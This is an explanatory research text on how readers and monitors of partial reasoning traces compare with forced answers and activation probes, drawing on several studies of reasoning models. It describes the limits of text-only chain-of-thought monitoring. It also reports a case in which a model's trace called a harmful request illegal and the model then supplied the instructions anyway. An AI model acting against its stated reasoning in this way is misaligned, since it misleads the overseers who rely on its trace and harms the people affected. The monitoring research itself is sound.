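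## When does the reader's report differ from what the reasoning model would answer?

A reader of any size can report a different answer from the one the reasoning model would give if stopped at the same point. Sometimes this is a misreading, where the text favors an answer but the reader misses it. In other cases it is an unwritten answer, which the reasoning model would already give but its text doesn't yet favor. A better reader or prompt can reduce misreadings, but even a perfect reader couldn't find an unwritten answer in the text.

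### Misreadings

The examples below are invented and use the planet and dice questions from earlier sections.

| Mistake | End of the prefix | Careless report | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the last option mentioned for the favored one | "So it must be Mercury. Jupiter, the last option, turns in about ten hours." | Jupiter | Mercury |
| Taking a hypothetical for a conclusion | "Mercury looks right. If they meant one turn relative to the stars, it would be Venus." | Venus | Mercury |
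| Taking a sub-result for the answer | "6 of the 36 outcomes work, so the probability m/n is 1/6." | 1/6 | 7 |

A reader has many chances to make such mistakes on real traces. Ivanova and colleagues reproduce one in which a Qwen3 model counts the ways to assign ice-cream flavors to a baseball team. It finds 2,016 ways, but the problem asks for the remainder after division by 1,000, which is 16. The model reaches 16 and then checks its answer 13 times without changing it. Several checks restate the total of 2,016, so a reader could report that instead of 16. Most checks also open with a phrase such as "But wait", so a cautious reader could return "N/A" long after the model had settled on 16.

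### Unwritten answers

Suppose a trace on the planet question has only listed the four options, and the reasoning model would answer Venus if forced to answer at that point. A reader that returns "N/A" has read the text correctly, although its report differs from the forced answer.

Boppana and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, which is mainly a matter of recall. Their probe gave option B a probability above 90 percent before R1 had written any reasoning. The probe's confidence didn't change while R1 wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and then went through all four options three times. Their prompt told Gemini to treat a review of the options as neutral evidence, so a reader that followed the rules should have abstained unless a review included a judgment such as "B fits best". From that point on, the trace would have contained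 the answer.

The text can also favor a different answer from the one the model gives. In the tonsil question, the reasoning in the trace led to C, but the model answered D. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) shows a similar case with a harmful request, where the model wrote in its trace that the task was illegal and that it shouldn't help, then provided the instructions anyway.

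### Telling them apart

Comparing the reader's report with the forced answer and the eventual answer narrows down the possible explanations. In this table, the eventual answer is always B.

| Reader | Forced answer | Eventual answer | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| N/A | B | B | An unwritten answer, or a leaning that the reader missed or judged too weak |
| A | B | B | A misreading, or a text that favors A while the model would already answer B |
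| A | A | B | The reasoning changed after the cut, and the reader was probably right about the text |
| N/A | A | B | The model had a provisional answer that its text didn't show, or the interruption made it guess |
| B | A | B | The interruption disturbed the model, or the reader anticipated a change or solved the question itself |

When the forced and eventual answers are both B but the reader reports something else, the three answers alone don't show whether the reader misread the prefix or the reasoning model favored B without writing that down. The simplest check is to ask several people who haven't seen the forced or eventual answer which option the prefix favors. If they name B, the reader misread the prefix. If they think it favors no option, the model's answer was probably unwritten.

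The same division works for average accuracy. Anwar and colleagues distinguish an ideal monitor that sees the prompt and the written trace from one that also sees the activations, and they derive an upper limit on the difference between the two. Let A_act and A_text be the accuracies of these ideal monitors, and A_reader the accuracy of an actual reader. Then

A_act − A_reader = (A_act − A_text) + (A_text − A_reader).

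The first bracket is the loss from unwritten answers and the second is the loss from misreading. Nobody can measure A_text directly, but every method that uses only the text gives a lower bound on it. If a person or a trained text classifier beats the reader by 10 points, misreading accounts for at least 10 points of the reader's shortfall.

The division is useful only if A_text stands for what an ideal reader could do from the meaning of the words, without the model's weights. A language model computes its activations from the prompt and the text, so a monitor that could run an exact copy of the model would lose nothing by seeing only the text.

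### When text and activations change together

Boppana and colleagues contrast the "New World Order" trace with the trace for a question about what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3. In Python 2, this line prints the first item of the tuple, but in Python 3 it causes an error because `print` requires parentheses. The probe initially favored option B, which fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent after the model had considered each choice. At step 38, the model began to discuss the difference between the two versions, and the probe switched to the new answer at about the same time.

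If a reader had reported B shortly before step 38, it would have missed the eventual answer, but not because it misread the trace or because the reasoning model had an answer it hadn't written down.

Boppana and colleagues tested how often text and activations change together across many traces. They defined a probe shift as a change of at least 20 percent in the top answer's probability between consecutive steps, then checked whether the trace reconsidered its reasoning within the next ten steps. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as in stretches without one. GPT-OSS reconsidered 59 percent of the time after a shift and 35 percent of the time without one. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 showed no such pattern, and GPT-OSS reconsidered less often after a shift. The results also changed substantially with the window size and the threshold for a shift, so the text and activations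 may match more closely in the Python trace than they usually do.

### Before and after the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three reasoning models to answer after every sentence of their traces on mathematics, logic and science problems. They sorted each position in the trace into one of three stages, using a confidence threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no reasoning and its confidence with the full trace.

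- No-guess: confidence is at or below the threshold.
- Mid-guess: confidence is above the threshold, but the forced answer differs from the final one.
- Final-guess: confidence is above the threshold and the forced answer matches the final one.

The change to the final answer was usually abrupt. In 3,119 traces from the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Its position depended mostly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the trace, and GPT-OSS after 43 to 68 percent.

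Before the boundary, even an accurate reader will often disagree with the eventual answer. In the no-guess stage, "N/A" is usually the right report. In the mid-guess stage, the model would give a wrong answer with some confidence (an average likelihood of 0.69 for GPT-OSS on competition mathematics), so a reader that correctly reports that answer is marked wrong when compared with the eventual one. Running the model on the same problem again doesn't average these errors out, because different traces often shared mid-guesses. In pairs of GPT-OSS traces, a median of 71 percent of the distinct mid-guesses appeared in both. Traces with mid-guesses were also more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer, so an early report on a long trace deserves extra caution.

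An agreement curve averaged over many traces can rise smoothly even when the answer emerges abruptly in each one. For example, if 100 traces each jump to their final answer in one step, and ten of the jumps fall in each tenth of the trace, average agreement rises in an almost straight line.

After the boundary, expressions of doubt become a poor guide to whether the model has settled on an answer. Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that opened with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" and found them about equally common before and after the boundary. A reader that treats every "wait" as a sign that the question is still open will therefore abstain too often late in the trace. Boppana and colleagues found that changes of course were about half as common, per step, in R1 traces where the probe was confident throughout. But they compared whole traces, while Scalena and colleagues compared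 positions within a trace. They also asked Gemini to flag only genuine changes of course instead of counting opening words. Frequent changes of course may suggest that a question is hard for the model, but they don't show where in the trace the model settles on an answer.

Scalena and colleagues' experiment with altered numbers suggests that much of what determines the answer comes before the boundary. On problems from the 2025 AIME, they slightly changed 20 percent of the numbers and made GPT-OSS answer again. It gave its original answer 61 percent of the time when the changes were in the text up to the boundary and the trace ended there, and 95 percent of the time when the changes were in the text after the boundary. On such problems, a reader that still finds no favored answer just after the boundary has probably missed something, though it may need to do a short calculation to find it.

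This may not hold for easy questions. The researchers dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which would exclude many questions like the one about the "New World Order". They also didn't test a reader, so we don't know how soon after the boundary its report would match the model's answer.

### Comparing text with activations

Two studies compared predictions from text with predictions from activations on partial traces. Chan and colleagues predicted whether the final response would be safe, and *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) predicted whether the final answer would be correct. Neither study predicted which answer the model would give.

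#### Will the response be safe?

Chan and colleagues gave harmful requests to five reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model write a new response from each prefix. An automated judge labeled each response safe or unsafe. The target was therefore the response the model would give if it stopped reasoning at the cut, which is closer to a forced answer than to an eventual one.

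The probe was a linear classifier that used the activations at the last token of the prefix. The table gives F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model. F1 combines the share of safe responses that a method finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are right, and a perfect score is 100.

| Method | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
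| ModernBERT, trained on the text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Harmful-content classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

Seven computer science graduate students made predictions for 60 traces. Those who had seen 100 labeled examples averaged an F1 of 52, compared with 57 for those who hadn't. A probe trained on the same 100 examples did better than both groups and GPT-4.1 with the examples in its prompt. The students reported that traces rarely gave a definite sign of what would follow. Some relied on length or on words such as "illegal", but neither helped.

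The human results make unwritten answers a more plausible explanation. Chan and colleagues also inspected thousands of traces and found that all were in coherent English, so the readers weren't failing to understand the language. However, people can miss patterns in a text, and 60 traces is a small sample.

The probe's advantage also depends on the measure. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe had an F1 of 58.0, compared with 52.4 for the best text classifier. But the text classifier had a larger area under the precision-recall curve (61.1 compared with 54.2), a measure that doesn't depend on a single cutoff.

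The study tested the probe on predicting the response at the end of the full trace from an earlier prefix. The probe's F1 rose from about 50 with no reasoning to between 75 and 80 with the whole trace. The study didn't test the text-based methods on this task, so it doesn't show how much worse than the probe a reader would do.

#### Will the answer be correct?

Afzal and colleagues prompted two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to reason step by step on three sets of mathematics problems. Half of the answers in their balanced data were correct, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The probe was a small neural network, and the text-only method was BERT, a 2018 language model that classifies text. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy, then the probe's.

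| Model and problems | No reasoning | Half the trace | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA (algebra) | 53.5 / 60.0 | 53.5 / 60.1 | 50.6 / 69.4 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1 / 76.4 | 67.4 / 76.5 | 66.9 / 75.9 |
| Llama, Cn-k12 (school exams) | 66.2 / 69.1 | 64.3 / 67.2 | 62.4 / 70.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1 / 64.7 | 63.7 / 65.1 | 71.8 / 80.2 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8 / 71.8 | 68.6 / 74.2 | 69.6 / 75.9 |
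| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 65.5 / 67.1 | 64.8 / 67.8 | 68.5 / 71.4 |

The probe beats BERT in every cell, but some of its lead must come from BERT being a weak reader. On all three sets of Llama traces, BERT was less accurate with the full trace than with none of it, which shouldn't happen with a good reader.

On Mistral's AQuA traces, BERT beat the probe at five of the eleven points tested, including every one from 60 to 90 percent of the trace. Afzal and colleagues found that Mistral's wrong solutions often included a claim that the question's answer options contained a mistake, and BERT may have learned to recognize this. Ivanova and colleagues also found that reading the text worked better than probing for detecting whether a model had deferred to a professor's hint. GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 from the text of complete traces and the best probe scored 0.66, although an attention probe scored higher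 on an unfamiliar type of question.

Correctness is less closely related than safety to which answer the trace favors. After line 4 of the invented dice trace, which gives 42, any competent reader can tell that the text favors 42, but judging whether 42 is correct requires checking the mathematics. A text-based method could therefore do badly at Afzal and colleagues' task and still name the favored answer almost every time.

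### Are forced answers and probes good enough to judge a reader by?

Forced answers and probes can both fail to show what the model would answer, so a reader that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. Afzal and colleagues stopped Llama after 99 percent of its reasoning and told it to give the answer in two or three words if it already knew it. In samples of 100 problems from each dataset, the forced answer matched the uninterrupted one 81 times on AQuA, 88 on Cn-k12 and only 57 on Olympiad. Forced answering also became less accurate late in the traces of some distilled models. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the words they added to elicit an answer could push a model to commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating.

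A probe is closer to a forecast, so it may pick up signs of the answer the reasoning is likely to reach before the model would give that answer itself.

The two methods have different weaknesses. Forced answering involves no training, so it can't have learned a shortcut from finished traces, and the probe reads the trace without interrupting the model. When both methods give B and the model also ends on B, an error in either method is much less likely to explain the agreement. Such agreement was common even at the start of MMLU-Redux traces, and the random-label control makes it unlikely that the probe was solving the questions itself.

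The wording of the interruption matters too. Afzal and colleagues gave a chat model a new instruction in the middle of its work, which is probably more disruptive than closing R1's reasoning with its usual marker. The low match on Olympiad is a reason to test each forcing prompt on complete or nearly complete traces. If a prompt can't recover the eventual answer from those, its disagreements with a reader on earlier prefixes mean little.

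Agreement between the two methods doesn't prove that the model has already chosen an answer. A forced answer shows what the model can produce immediately, and the model may work out that answer only when it is stopped. To support a claim about answers the model hasn't written yet, the experimenter should use prefixes where the forced answer, the probe and most fresh continuations agree, and report how many prefixes this excludes.

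### What the reader measures

The reader estimates which answer the partial trace favors, though it sometimes misreads the trace. The answer the trace favors is evidence of what the reasoning model would answer, but the two can differ, and the strength of the evidence depends on the type of question.

Suppose an experimenter tests 100 prefixes from easy recall questions, and the reasoning model would already give its eventual answer at 80 of them. The reader names that answer at 30 of the 80, names some answer at two of the other 20, and abstains at the remaining 68. The model would then already give its eventual answer in 30 of the 32 cases where the reader names an answer (94 percent) and in 50 of the 68 cases where the reader abstains (74 percent). Since the rate across all 100 prefixes is 80 percent, an abstention is only weak evidence that the model is undecided.

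On 100 prefixes from harder questions, the model might have its eventual answer at only 40. If the reader names that answer at 34 of the 40 and names an answer at two of the other 60, a named answer is again right about the model 94 percent of the time. But the model now has its eventual answer in only six of the 64 cases where the reader abstains, or 9 percent, so "N/A" from the same reader is good evidence that the model has not yet reached its answer.
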